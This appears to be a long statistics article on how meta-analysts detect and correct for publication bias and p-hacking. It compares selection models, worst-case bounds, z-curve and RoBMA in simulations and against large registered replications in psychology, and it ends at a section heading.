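The estimated bias is the same in medicine and psychology, but adjusting for it lowers the probability of an effect far more in psychology. That probability depends on how strong the evidence was to begin with, so it is a poor measure of how much researchers withhold. According to *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026), Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele estimated the selection itself in medicine and psychology and found it generally mild. The exception was developmental psychology, though they had only five meta-analyses from that field.

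### How strong would selection have to be?

A meta-analysis of ten studies rarely has enough data to reliably estimate the relative chance that a result was published. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) instead assume a degree of selection and calculate its consequences. They call a result affirmative if it is significant in the favoured direction. If affirmative results are three times as likely to be published as the rest, counting each nonaffirmative result three times corrects for the selection, just as pollsters give extra weight to groups that seldom answer surveys.

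In the 100-study example, readers see 50 significant results averaging 0.42 and 25 nonsignificant ones averaging 0.18. Counting the nonsignificant results twice gives an average of 0.30, the true effect. An analyst who doesn't know how many times as likely significant results are to be reported can calculate what ratio would lower the average to a chosen value. Lowering it to 0.25 would require significant results to be nearly five times as likely to be reported as nonsignificant ones. No ratio could lower the average below 0.18, because that is the average of the nonsignificant results alone.

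The worst case is therefore easy to calculate. In *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, Mathur (2024) discards every affirmative study and runs an ordinary meta-analysis on the rest. In a published meta-analysis of 99 trials of lumbar puncture, atraumatic needles, which have a blunt tip instead of a cutting one, halved the risk of headache (risk ratio 0.50). The 68 nonaffirmative trials alone gave a risk ratio of 0.71, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.79, so selection of this kind could not explain the benefit. In a meta-analysis of a class of cancer drugs, excluding the affirmative trials moved the hazard ratio for disease progression or death from 0.82 to 1.03, and the benefit disappeared.

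A treatment may work even if its benefit disappears in the worst-case estimate. That estimate averages only the nonaffirmative studies, which are the less successful ones, so it is too low even when researchers report everything. In a sample of meta-analyses from several disciplines, the worst-case estimate had the same direction as the original in 66%, and its confidence interval excluded zero in only 25%. When the worst case is inconclusive, the required ratio is more informative. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) finds that the worst case weakens the evidence that the pandemic reduced learning, but that only very strong selection could reverse the direction of the effect.

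Mathur's method works with few studies, and if p-hacking produces affirmative results, discarding those results keeps the estimate conservative. The method can't produce an estimate when every published study is affirmative. It also assumes that researchers don't favour larger estimates among the nonaffirmative results. In the social comparison trials, where negative results seem to be missing, the nonaffirmative studies would be a biased sample too, and the estimate meant as a worst case would be too optimistic.

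### Worst-case bounds

Copas and Dan Jackson published a bound in 2004 that does not assume any threshold. They asked how large the bias could be if researchers publish *N* studies and withhold *M* others. Their only assumption about selection is that larger studies are at least as likely to appear as smaller ones. The bias then cannot exceed

(Σ 1/σ) / (Σ 1/σ²) × φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)) / *p*

Here *p* is the share of studies published, *N* / (*N* + *M*), σ² is a study's squared standard error plus the variance of the true effects, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z-statistic. The sums run over the published studies. The first part of the formula is a typical standard error, and the second is the average of the top fraction *p* of a normal distribution, because in the worst case only the highest estimates are published. For the seven gambling trials, whose combined effect was 0.52, the bound is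 as follows.

| Hidden trials | Share published | Largest possible bias | Lowest possible corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 21 | 25% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 63 | 10% | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 168 | 4% | 0.52 | 0.00 |

About 35 hidden trials could make the combined effect nonsignificant. Rosenthal's fail-safe N for the same meta-analysis is 74, because he assumes that the hidden trials average zero, while Copas and Jackson allow them to be the least favourable ones.

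The assumption about study size can fail when publication depends on the z-statistic. If true effects vary, the treatment may do harm in some trials. A large trial where it does harm will show this clearly and may go unpublished, while a small one may be inconclusive and still be published. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed in simulations that the bias from such selection often exceeds the 2004 bound (*Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*).

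They derived a wider bound that also covers any model in which the chance of publication rises or falls steadily with the z-statistic, or with its distance from zero. This bound has no simple formula, so a computer has to search for the worst case. In most of their simulations, it was one to three times as wide as the original. They also reanalyzed an example from the 2004 paper, 14 trials of corticosteroids given to prevent deaths among premature infants. One common selection model gave corrected estimates outside the original bound when less than 40% of trials were published, but outside the wider bound only when 10% or less were.

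All of these bounds depend on how many studies are hidden, which analysts cannot determine from the published results without further assumptions. A trial registry sometimes gives the number. Andrews and Kasy show how to use it even when the missing results are unknown. Each registered but unreported study adds a term to the likelihood, equal to the probability that a study of its kind would go unreported. Analysts can then estimate the weights under weaker assumptions than they would need with the published results alone.

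## How reliable are the methods when the truth is simulated?

All the methods described so far make assumptions about unreported results. In a real literature, an analyst cannot compare a corrected estimate with the true effect or count the unpublished studies. Statisticians therefore test the methods on simulated literatures, in which they set the true effects and decide which results to withhold.

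### How a simulation works

A typical simulation has four steps:

1. Choose a data-generating mechanism. This fixes the average true effect, how much the true effects vary, the sizes of the studies and the rule for withholding results.
2. Generate studies and apply the rule until the set contains the required number of reported results.
3. Apply each method to the reported results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often 1,000 times, and compare the output of each method with the truth.

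The researchers then change the settings and start again. Each combination of settings is called a condition.

For methods that correct the average effect, bias is the average difference between the estimates and the true effect. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so most simulations also report the root mean squared error, which includes every error and gives more weight to large ones. Another measure is coverage, the percentage of runs in which a method's confidence interval contains the true effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.20. One method always estimates 0.30, and another estimates 0.00 in half of the runs and 0.40 in the rest. The second method has no bias, but its root mean squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the first. If both give intervals extending 0.15 either side of the estimate, the first method has 100% coverage and the second has 0%.

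Type I error and power apply to two different tests. For a test of publication bias, a Type I error means flagging a fully reported literature, and power is the share of selectively reported literatures that the test flags. For a test of the corrected effect, a Type I error means finding an effect when the true average is zero.

A method can detect selection well but correct for it poorly. Renkewitz and Keiner (2019), in *How to Detect Publication Bias in Psychological Research*, simulated treatments with no effect and published only the significant results. On average, it took 600 studies to produce 30 published ones, leaving 570 missing. Trim-and-fill detected reasonably well that studies were missing, but estimated on average that only 9.4 were. Anyone relying on its corrected average would have concluded that the selection had done little harm.

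### Correcting the average effect

Carter, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting for bias in psychology*, ran one of the first broad comparisons of corrections by researchers who were not proposing a method of their own. They simulated psychology experiments with several levels of publication bias, p-hacking and heterogeneity, using study sizes taken from the published literature. They compared an ordinary random-effects average with trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE, the average of adequately powered studies, p-curve, p-uniform and a selection model. No method was best in all conditions. They advised meta-analysts to report several corrections, consider where each one fails, and explain how the conclusion depends on which conditions are plausible.

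Earlier simulations often reached conflicting conclusions. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) reviews 25 simulation studies of these corrections, published from 1984 onwards. Many introduced a new method and compared it with a few other methods under conditions its developers had chosen. These choices can determine which method performs best. Trim-and-fill assumes that the studies with the lowest effects are missing, so a simulation that removes those studies will favour it. A simulation that withholds nonsignificant results at random will favour a selection model with a step at the significance threshold.

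To compare methods under the same conditions, Hong and Reed (2021), in *Using Monte Carlo experiments to select meta-analytic estimators*, recreated the simulations from four earlier studies, including Carter's. They ran 1,620 experiments with 11 estimators and judged the estimators on bias, mean squared error and coverage. Part of the disagreement came from the choice of measure, because an estimator with small errors could still have poor coverage. The ranking also depended on how many estimates the meta-analysis contained and how much the true effects varied.

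Bartoš and colleagues turned Hong and Reed's collection into a living benchmark, which researchers can keep adding to. It stores the simulated data sets and each method's results, so developers can test a new method on conditions that other people designed. Anyone who designs new conditions can run the existing methods on them. The first version covers the four sets of simulations that Hong and Reed recreated.

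Bartoš and colleagues' most important result concerns the significance test that accompanies a corrected effect. They calculated the test's positive likelihood ratio, the probability of a significant result when there is an effect divided by the probability when there is none. The ratio was low for every method except RoBMA, because the others often found effects that did not exist. For example, if a method gives a significant corrected effect in 90% of literatures with a real effect and 60% of those without one, the ratio is 1.5, and a significant result would raise the probability of a real effect from 50% to only 60%. A test with 80% power and a 5% Type I error rate has a ratio of 16 and would raise it to 94%.

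Nonsignificant corrected effects were more informative than significant ones. In the same example, the corrected effect would be nonsignificant in 10% of literatures with a real effect and 40% of those without one, so a nonsignificant result would lower the probability of a real effect from 50% to 20%. An analyst can therefore put more trust in a correction that makes an effect nonsignificant than in one that leaves it significant.

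In the benchmark, p-uniform* performed about as well as other selection models in two of the four sets of simulations but behaved erratically in the other two, apparently because some of the literatures contained few or no nonsignificant results. Among the uncorrected methods, the fixed-effect average had smaller errors than the random-effects average because it gives small studies less weight.

Selection models sometimes give no estimate, and this tends to happen with the most difficult data sets. Leaving the failed runs out of a comparison can make a fragile method look better than one that always gives an estimate. Bartoš and colleagues recommend reporting how often each method fails and comparing results under different ways of handling the failures, such as substituting the simpler method an analyst would fall back on.

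### Detecting selection

Renkewitz and Keiner compared methods for detecting publication bias rather than correcting for it: Begg's test, Egger's test, trim-and-fill, the test of excess significance, a test based on p-uniform, and the test of insufficient variance, which Schimmack introduced in 2014. The last test relies on the fact that the z-statistics of fully reported studies should have a variance of at least 1. Withholding nonsignificant results leaves z-statistics that are closer together, which can push their variance below 1.

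One simulation covered 2,640 conditions, with sets of 5 to 50 studies and 1,000 sets per condition. The tests did best when researchers withheld every nonsignificant result and all the studies measured the same true effect. When that effect was zero, the insufficient-variance and p-uniform tests detected the selection more than 70% of the time with only five studies.

Two realistic changes removed most of this power. One was heterogeneity in the true effects. When these effects had a standard deviation of 0.3, no test reached 40% power with ten studies, even though researchers still withheld every nonsignificant result. The insufficient-variance test lost power because differences between the true effects raised the average variance of the z-statistics, from 1 to about 2.6 in fully reported sets. Selection then had to remove much more of the spread to bring the variance below 1.

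The other change was to publish 10% of the nonsignificant results. If a treatment has no effect, 5% of studies are significant and published, and another 9.5% are nonsignificant and published, so about two-thirds of the published results are nonsignificant. The average published effect fell from 0.50 to 0.15. With up to 50 studies, every test except the test of excess significance had less than 30% power.

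The two changes together produced the most worrying results. When the average true effect was zero and the standard deviation was 0.2 or 0.3, the average published effect was about 0.30. Effects of this size are common in psychological meta-analyses. Every test except the test of excess significance detected the selection less than 10% of the time. That test had more power, but it gave too many false alarms when true effects varied, and Renkewitz and Keiner advise against using it with more than ten studies.

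These conditions are common in psychology. Renkewitz and Keiner cite a survey of 187 meta-analyses in which half of the estimated standard deviations exceeded 0.2 and 30% exceeded 0.3. The median psychological meta-analysis had 12 studies. They also cite a review of 83 meta-analyses from *Psychological Bulletin* in which only 29% of the individual results were significant, so most of those literatures were unlike the simulations in which every nonsignificant result was missing.

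P-hacking made selection easier to detect. In some conditions, simulated researchers started with 20 people per group and kept adding participants until the result was significant or the groups reached 40. This produced many p-values just below .05, a pattern most of the tests are sensitive to. Renkewitz and Keiner warn that they simulated an extreme form of p-hacking, and that detection would improve less if fewer researchers p-hacked or if they used other techniques.

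### Do larger literatures help?

Schimmack's *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, released in July 2026, examined whether the tests do better with 100, 300 or 1,000 studies. The simulation has 5,184 conditions, combining these three set sizes with:

- four average effects, from 0 to 0.6, and four levels of heterogeneity
- three study sizes, from 50 to 200 participants
- four shares of false positives among the significant results, from 0% to 60%
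- three distributions of true effects: a normal curve, a normal curve cut off at one end, and a skewed distribution with many small effects and a few large ones
- three selection rules: none, a step and a graded rule.

Under the step rule, every nonsignificant result had the same chance of being reported. Under the graded rule, the chance changed gradually instead of jumping at the significance threshold. Both rules were designed to withhold about 70% of nonsignificant results.

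Schimmack compared six tests: the incredibility test, the replication index, the proportion of statistical significance test, a caliper test with bands extending 20% either side of 1.96, a one-step selection model, and z-curve. Their average false-alarm rates were mostly close to 5% or lower. None reached 80% power averaged over all the conditions. The selection model and z-curve performed better overall than the other four, and the table shows how often each detected the selection.

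| False positives among significant results | Studies | Selection model, step rule | Z-curve, step rule | Selection model, graded rule | Z-curve, graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77% | 43% | 37% | 46% |
| None | 1,000 | 95% | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| 20% | 100 | 38% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 58% | 41% | 21% | 33% |
| 40% | 100 | 36% | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| 40% | 1,000 | 43% | 31% | 10% | 27% |
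| 60% | 100 | 37% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| 60% | 1,000 | 52% | 34% | 7% | 33% |

The selection model did well only when there were no false positives and selection followed a step rule, as the model assumes. When a fifth of the significant results were false positives, its power with 100 studies fell from 77% to 38%. Changing to the graded rule lowered power to 12%, about twice the model's false-alarm rate of 6%.

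Z-curve was less sensitive to the selection rule, but its power was also low in most conditions. Its small lead under the graded rule when there were no false positives is partly due to a higher false-alarm rate (9% with 100 studies, compared with 6% for the selection model). The comparison is also harder to interpret because the paper sometimes describes the set sizes as the total number of studies and sometimes as the number of significant ones. Z-curve uses only the significant results, so the difference between the two counts could be large.

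An analyst can tell in advance when z-curve's test for selection is likely to be useful. Its power approached 80% when there were more than 300 significant results and the z-statistics became less frequent from 2 to 3. Such a decline suggests that many studies had low power and that a complete literature would therefore contain many nonsignificant results. If the distribution between 2 and 3 is flat or rising, the test is much less likely to detect selection, however many results are missing.

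### A correction in the wrong direction

A misspecified selection model can make worse errors than failing to detect selection. Schimmack first simulated studies that matched the model's assumptions. All had the same sample size, the same true effect and about 50% power, and he withheld half of the nonsignificant results. The model estimated the average effect accurately and gave nonsignificant results a weight of 0.54, close to the true 0.50.

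He then broke both of its assumptions. The true effects averaged zero but were skewed, with most slightly below zero and a few very large. The chance that a result was reported changed gradually with the study's power instead of jumping at the threshold. He again withheld half of the nonsignificant results.

| | True value | No correction | Selection model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 0 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
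| Standard deviation of true effects | 0.40 | – | 0.48 |
| Weight for nonsignificant results | 0.50 | – | 1.20 |

A weight of 1.20 implies that nonsignificant results were more likely to be reported than significant ones, when in fact they were less likely. The model therefore raised the average effect when it should have lowered it, probably because a normal curve has to be wide to account for the few very large effects. A curve that wide predicts fewer results near zero than the literature contained, so the weight rises above 1 to make up the difference. The graded rule left no sharp drop at 1.96 to counteract this.

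The confidence interval for the weight ran from 1.11 to 1.30, so an analyst would have had no warning that the estimate was wrong. More studies would have narrowed the interval without moving it closer to 0.50. Z-curve did only slightly better on the same data. It correctly estimated that the share of significant results was too high, by 13 percentage points, but the 90% interval ran from −5 to +20 points. Its test was therefore not significant either, despite more than 2,000 significant results.

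### Conflicts of interest

The comparison favours z-curve, which Schimmack helped develop. He took the design from an earlier study that he and Bartoš had used to check z-curve's confidence intervals, so he had reason to expect good coverage. The conditions also break the selection model's assumptions more often than z-curve's. Both the step rule and the graded selection in his example fit z-curve's assumption that reporting depends on whether a result is significant or on the study's chance of reaching significance. None of the conditions included p-hacking or a preference for larger significant effects, both of which can distort z-curve's estimates.

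He also left out RoBMA. He argued that its regression models would contribute little because study sizes did not vary within a condition, and that it could not outperform a selection model with the correct step. This argument is reasonable for the step rule but weaker for the graded rule, where the selection model's step was wrong.

His recommendations have changed. Replication Index's *The Replicability Index Is the Most Powerful Tool to Detect Publication Bias* (2020) recommended his replication index as a default test, but in the 2026 simulation both z-curve and the selection model performed better overall. The finding that z-curve has low power is more credible than his ranking of the methods because it goes against his interests.

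Bartoš is one of the developers of RoBMA, the only method in the benchmark whose significant results were informative. He discloses this and points out that other researchers designed all the simulations, so he could not choose conditions that suited his method. But he and his colleagues chose the settings for the rival methods and which performance measures to add, including the likelihood ratios on which RoBMA stood out. The RoBMA team had already evaluated their method on the same simulations, so its success there may not carry over to new ones. The data, code and results are public, so others can change the settings or add conditions.

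### What a nonsignificant test means

A nonsignificant test for publication bias can be weak evidence that a literature is fully reported, though meta-analysts often report it as reassurance. In simulated literatures of 100 studies each, where a fifth of the significant results were false positives, z-curve's test flagged 11% of those selectively reported under Schimmack's step rule and 2% of those fully reported. If half of all such literatures were selectively reported, a nonsignificant result would lower the probability of selection from 50% to only 48%.

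In the best case for 100 studies, the selection model flags 77% of the selected literatures and 6% of the complete ones, and a nonsignificant test result would lower the probability of selection to 20%. But an analyst who sees only the published results does not know how many of the significant ones are false positives or which selection rule applied, so cannot tell which simulated figures apply.

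A nonsignificant test can be evidence against extreme selection in a set of very similar studies, such as close replications. It does not justify concluding that a literature is complete or that its uncorrected average is reliable. Renkewitz and Keiner recommend using a 10% significance level for small sets of studies and splitting varied studies into more similar groups before testing. Smaller groups reduce power, but Renkewitz and Keiner expect the lower heterogeneity to often outweigh this loss.

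### Reporting an interval for the amount of selection

Schimmack proposes that meta-analysts stop asking whether selection occurred and estimate how much of it is compatible with the data. The result would be a confidence interval for the share of nonsignificant results that are missing. Z-curve can provide one by comparing the observed discovery rate (ODR) with the expected discovery rate (EDR). The weight for nonsignificant results is:

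weight = EDR × (1 − ODR) / (ODR × (1 − EDR))

In the earlier example of 100 studies, half of all the results were significant, as were two-thirds of the reported ones. The formula gives a weight of 0.5, which means half of the nonsignificant results are missing.

Schimmack applied this to a meta-analysis of 862 results from priming studies, which test whether incidental cues change people's behaviour. The uncorrected average effect was 0.37.

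| Method | Estimated share of nonsignificant results missing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Selection model | 38% | 27% to 49% |
| Z-curve | 59% | 0% to 86% |

Z-curve's interval includes zero, so it is compatible with a complete literature, but also with one missing six out of seven nonsignificant results. When Schimmack fixed the selection model's weight at either end of that interval, the average effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.37. A reader who saw only that the test was nonsignificant would miss this uncertainty.

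An interval can also support the conclusion that selection is limited. Schimmack ran the six tests on 74 meta-analyses in applied psychology, and even the most sensitive test flagged only 11% of them. Z-curve estimated an average excess of significant results of 7 percentage points, with an interval from 0 to 14. This interval is better evidence of modest selection than the low detection rate, though it describes the average and gives little information about any single meta-analysis. Schimmack also cites the selection model's average weight of 1.43 as evidence of little selection, but this is less convincing because his own example shows that the model can give weights above 1 when half of the nonsignificant results are missing.

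The proposal depends on intervals wide enough to contain the true value. In Schimmack's simulation, z-curve's intervals contained the true amount of selection 97% of the time. The selection model's intervals did so about half the time, but 94% of the time when heterogeneity was low, there were no false positives and selection followed a step function. Van Zwet found much lower coverage for z-curve's expected discovery rate in some sets with few significant results, so the 97% may not apply to small meta-analyses.

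Schimmack argues that the upper end of the interval is a better worst case than the assumed weights in a sensitivity analysis, because it comes from the data. But the interval accounts for chance error only if z-curve's assumptions hold. If researchers prefer to report larger significant effects, z-curve can overestimate the expected discovery rate, by up to 10 percentage points in one simulation he cites. The upper end would then be too low. Sensitivity analyses and worst-case bounds therefore remain useful, particularly for a typical meta-analysis of a dozen studies, which has too few significant results for z-curve.

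## Do corrected estimates agree with large registered replications?

To test whether corrections work on real studies as well as simulated ones, statisticians need topics that have both a published literature and an independent measure of the same effect. Psychology has some of these topics because groups of laboratories have repeated well-known experiments together. The laboratories register a shared protocol before collecting data, pool their results, often from more than 2,000 participants, and publish the outcome whatever it is. Their combined estimate is precise, and selection can do little to distort it.

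Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, matched 15 large registered replications with meta-analyses of published studies on the same topics. The meta-analytic effect was significantly larger in 12 of the 15 pairs, and nearly three times as large on average. They concluded that correcting the meta-analyses with trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE or the three-parameter selection model did not substantially improve the agreement.

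### How far three corrections closed the gap

Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis*, reran the corrections on the same 15 pairs and reported each method's errors. The replications found a significant effect for eight topics and no significant effect for the other seven.

| Correction | Estimate relative to the replication | Average error | Root mean squared error | Effect found where the replication found none | Effect missed where the replication found one |
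|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random-effects average) | 2.6 times | 0.259 | 0.310 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.3 times | 0.206 | 0.259 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| Three-parameter selection model | 2.2 times | 0.195 | 0.245 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.3 times | 0.050 | 0.256 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 8 |

Trim-and-fill removed about a fifth of the average gap (it gave no estimate for one topic), and the selection model removed a quarter. Both still found effects in most of the topics where the replication found none. PET-PEESE removed four-fifths of the gap and found an effect in only one of those topics, but it missed half of the effects that the replications confirmed.

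PET-PEESE's root mean squared error was also no better than trim-and-fill's, because its estimates were too high for some topics and too low for others. Subtracting 0.259 from every uncorrected estimate in the table would bring the average error to zero and the root mean squared error to 0.17, lower than any of the three corrections achieved. Nobody could have known how much to subtract without the replications, so this is not a usable method. But it shows that PET-PEESE got the average roughly right while making the errors vary more from topic to topic than they did without correction. That variation matters because a meta-analyst usually has only one topic.

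### What a registered replication measures

These comparisons treat the replication's result as correct, but the laboratories test one version of an experiment, while a meta-analysis averages many. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, argue that the replicated version may often produce a smaller effect than the others.

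One of the 15 topics is imagined contact, the idea that imagining a friendly meeting with a member of another social group makes people more willing to have a real one. In the original experiment, non-Muslim British students imagined meeting a British Muslim. Researchers who followed it up chose groups that suited their own countries. In the registered replication, 34 of the 35 sites used Muslims as the group, although the sites were in nine countries where prejudice against Muslims probably varies. The replication may have measured the effect of that protocol accurately but underestimated the effect of a locally adapted version.

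Two members of the team, Molly Lewis and Michael Frank, had seen how much such details can matter. Their first replication of an experiment on category learning gave an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. They ran four more, gradually removing small differences from the original design, and the last gave 0.71. This was about four times their first result but still less than half the original, so the details of the method explain only part of the difference.

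Lewis and colleagues also suggest that researchers with more at stake in a finding run the experiment more carefully than laboratories that receive a protocol by email. They acknowledge that attempts to link experimenters' expertise to replication success have failed, so the evidence for this is weak. Another project repeated some earlier replications to see whether better protocols would reproduce the original findings. According to the Center for Open Science's announcement, *Replications of replications*, the results suggest that poor replication did not cause the earlier failures.

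Differences between participants do not seem to explain much either. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in Direct Replications in Psychology and Its Association With Effect Size*, examined 68 effects from 13 multi-laboratory projects and found no significant variation between laboratories for 48 of them (71%). If populations differed greatly in their response, we would expect more disagreement between sites. However, each project used the same materials everywhere, so this result does not show what would happen if researchers adapted them.

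A replication measures one protocol's effect well, but that effect may differ from the average effect in a varied literature. Bartoš and colleagues argue that these differences should largely cancel out over 15 topics, because some replications will produce stronger effects than the average study and others weaker ones. This is reasonable if the differences are random. But if standardised protocols usually weaken effects, a perfect correction would give estimates above the replications, and a method that matched them would be correcting too much.

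### Can publication bias explain the whole gap?

Kvarven's team took the remaining gap between corrected estimates and replication results as evidence that the corrections had failed. Lewis and colleagues point out that this assumes publication bias caused the gap, and they reanalysed the data to test that assumption.

They first found that topics with larger meta-analytic effects also had larger replication effects (r = 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.90). The line that best fits the 15 pairs is:

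replication effect = −0.18 + 0.80 × meta-analytic effect

A meta-analytic effect of 0.40 would predict a replication effect of 0.14, and one of 0.80 would predict 0.46. The "three times" figure is an average, and the overstatement is proportionally worse for small effects. The correlation is good evidence that these meta-analyses are informative, since a literature made up entirely of false positives could not predict the replications. It is not evidence against publication bias, because topics with larger true effects still end up with larger published effects even though selection for significance inflates small effects most.

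Lewis and colleagues also estimated how the true effects in each meta-analysis are spread around their average. In the median topic, about 20% of these effects were no larger than the replication's average. A replication result that low is therefore less surprising than the gap between the two averages suggests. But the calculation doesn't correct the published studies for selection, which may have shifted the whole range upwards.

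Their main argument rests on Mathur's worst-case estimate, which leaves out the affirmative results. They could calculate it for 13 topics. The average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but the worst-case estimate was still larger than the replication's for eight topics and above zero for 12. They concluded that publication bias, however severe, probably could not explain the whole gap.

This conclusion is too strong, because the worst-case estimate is too high if researchers also withhold negative results, as they seem to have done in the social comparison trials. Suppose a treatment has no effect, each study has 25 people per group, and researchers withhold every negative result. The remaining nonsignificant results would average about 0.20, more than the average of 0.17 that Lewis and colleagues found. The worst-case analysis is therefore consistent with two explanations, weaker replication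 protocols and a form of selection that the method does not cover.

### Newer corrections on the same topics

Bartoš and colleagues compared RoBMA, which averages many models of selection, with several other methods. RoBMA's estimates came closer to the replications than those from the three corrections that Kvarven's team tried.

| Correction | Estimate relative to the replication | Average error | Root mean squared error |
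|---|---|---|---|
| RoBMA | 1.2 times | 0.026 | 0.164 |
| P-curve | 2.4 times | 0.223 | 0.289 |
| P-uniform | 2.4 times | 0.225 | 0.288 |
| Adequately powered studies | 2.5 times | 0.239 | 0.295 |

A version of Andrews and Kasy's selection model had an even smaller ratio (1.04), but it produced estimates for only five of the 15 topics.

RoBMA removed 90% of the average gap using only the published results. This supports the view that selection caused most of the gap, because a gap due entirely to weaker replication protocols would not necessarily leave a pattern in those results for the models to detect. The support is limited because some of RoBMA's models respond to any link between effect size and study size, whatever its cause. Half of its models also assume that the effect is zero, which pulls the averaged estimate toward zero when the evidence is weak.

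To check whether RoBMA underestimates effects, its developers applied it to 28 sets of results from Many Labs 2, a multi-laboratory project in which there was no selection to correct. They found no systematic underestimation. Bartoš and Schimmack later used the same project to test for false alarms. For one effect, how the wording of a choice changes people's decisions, the 55 estimates averaged 0.44 and RoBMA gave moderate evidence against publication bias. Three of the other 27 data sets gave false alarms, in which the uncorrected model fit poorly and there was moderate evidence of bias.

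The 15 topics also influenced RoBMA's design, so its results on them are likely to be somewhat better than they would be on new topics. An earlier version with only two models of selection overestimated the replication effects by a factor of two. The developers then added PET and PEESE, citing PET-PEESE's performance in Kvarven's comparison, and tested the new version on the same comparison.

RoBMA was also inconclusive for 12 of the 15 topics. Its developers counted a Bayes factor above 10 as finding an effect and one below 1/10 as finding no effect. It found an effect for the other three topics, and the replications confirmed two of them. RoBMA's caution is an improvement on the uncorrected meta-analyses, which found an effect for every topic, but three conclusions are too few to show how reliable its conclusions are.

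### Forecasting replications in infant research

*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* corrects a meta-analysis for an assumed degree of selection, then forecasts the result at each replication site with an interval that allows for both chance error and real variation. Its two test cases come from ManyBabies, a group of laboratories that repeats influential experiments on infants.

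| | Infants' preference for speech directed at infants | Infants' preference for helpful characters |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | Effect of 0.67 from 34 studies | About two-thirds of infants chose the helper |
| Replication | Effect of 0.35 from 67 laboratories | 49% chose the helper, from 37 laboratories |

For speech, the replication confirmed the effect at about half its published size. For helpful characters, infants chose as if at random.

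Correcting for selection consistently reduced the tendency to forecast too large an effect. Adjusting for recorded differences between studies, such as the infants' ages and the experimental method, added little. This weakens the case that such differences explain the gap, though unrecorded differences may still matter. For the helper experiments, every forecast's intervals contained the site results less often than they should have, even after correction.

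In the accompanying simulations, when selection was strong, uncorrected forecasts exceeded the replication result more than 70% of the time, while corrected forecasts did so less than 55% of the time. But the corrections in these simulations used the true degree of selection. A team planning a real replication would have to take an estimate from other meta-analyses in its field, and the correction would be only as good as that estimate.

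### Predicting how many findings will replicate

Replication projects can also test z-curve's forecasts of how many significant findings will replicate. *How Can I Study from Below, that which Is Above?* (Sotola, 2023) collected the original test statistics for 163 findings that six large projects had tried to replicate. Of the replications, 85 (52.2%) were significant in the expected direction. Z-curve's forecast of 50.6% was more accurate than p-curve's.

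Sotola's forecast is the midpoint of two z-curve estimates, the expected replication rate and the expected discovery rate. He expected the first to be too high, because no replication repeats the original conditions exactly, and the second to be too low, because it includes the weaker studies that went unpublished. There is no theoretical reason for the two errors to be equal, and the midpoint can be right even when both estimates are wrong. For example, a replication rate of 60% and a discovery rate of 41% have the same midpoint as 75% and 26%, but the first pair would imply about 1.4 nonsignificant results for each significant one, and the second about 2.8. So the match is encouraging for forecasting replication, but it does not test z-curve's estimate of how many results are missing.

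The match is also limited evidence because, with 163 replications, the observed rate of 52% is uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction. A forecast of 45% or 59% would also have been consistent with it. Sotola's analyses of the findings that replicated and those that did not suggest that z-curve's accuracy varies between sets of studies.

### Applying selective reporting to registered data

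In all these comparisons, selection is inferred from the difference between a literature and a replication. *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse* (Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, 2023) instead started with data free of selection and worked out what selective reporting would have done to them. The data came from 10 registered replication projects with 211 samples, 14 outcomes and 34,357 participants. One project tested ego depletion, the theory that using self-control temporarily weakens it. Most of the projects had found average effects that did not differ significantly from zero, so a significant result in the expected direction would usually be misleading.

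The team worked as follows:

1. List the decisions that researchers could reasonably have made differently if the protocol had not fixed them, and register the list before analysing any data.
2. Calculate the effect for every workable combination of decisions in every laboratory's data.
3. Choose one result per laboratory, either at random or according to its significance, and combine the chosen results in a meta-analysis.
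4. Compare the averages that the different ways of choosing produce.

The decisions were ordinary, such as which ages to include, how to treat outliers, whether to exclude people who failed an attention check and whether to drop questions from a scale. Five options for age, four for outliers, three for attention checks and three for the scale give 180 analyses. Decisions specific to each project typically raised the number into the thousands.

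Despite this freedom, only about 30% of the 294 combinations of laboratory and outcome contained any significant effect in the expected direction. With one fixed analysis and no true effect, the figure would be 2.5%. P-hacking of this kind therefore makes a misleading result about 12 times as likely, but most studies of a null effect would still not produce one.

This helps to explain how a literature can show a clear effect where a replication finds none. With fixed analyses, researchers would have to withhold 39 studies for every false positive they published. If they tried every analysis on the list, they would have to withhold only about two. Few researchers would try thousands of analyses, so the true number is probably more than two. But the team varied only how researchers process collected data. Changing the statistical model or adding participants until a result became significant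 would also make false positives easier to produce.

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found that selecting results by significance could severely bias the meta-analytic average, and that the same analytic decision could raise the estimated effect in one laboratory and lower it in another following the same protocol. Which exclusion rule favours the hypothesis depends on chance features of each sample, so a reviewer can't identify p-hacking by looking for a rule that always favours it.

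## Do the methods find what regulators' files show was withheld?

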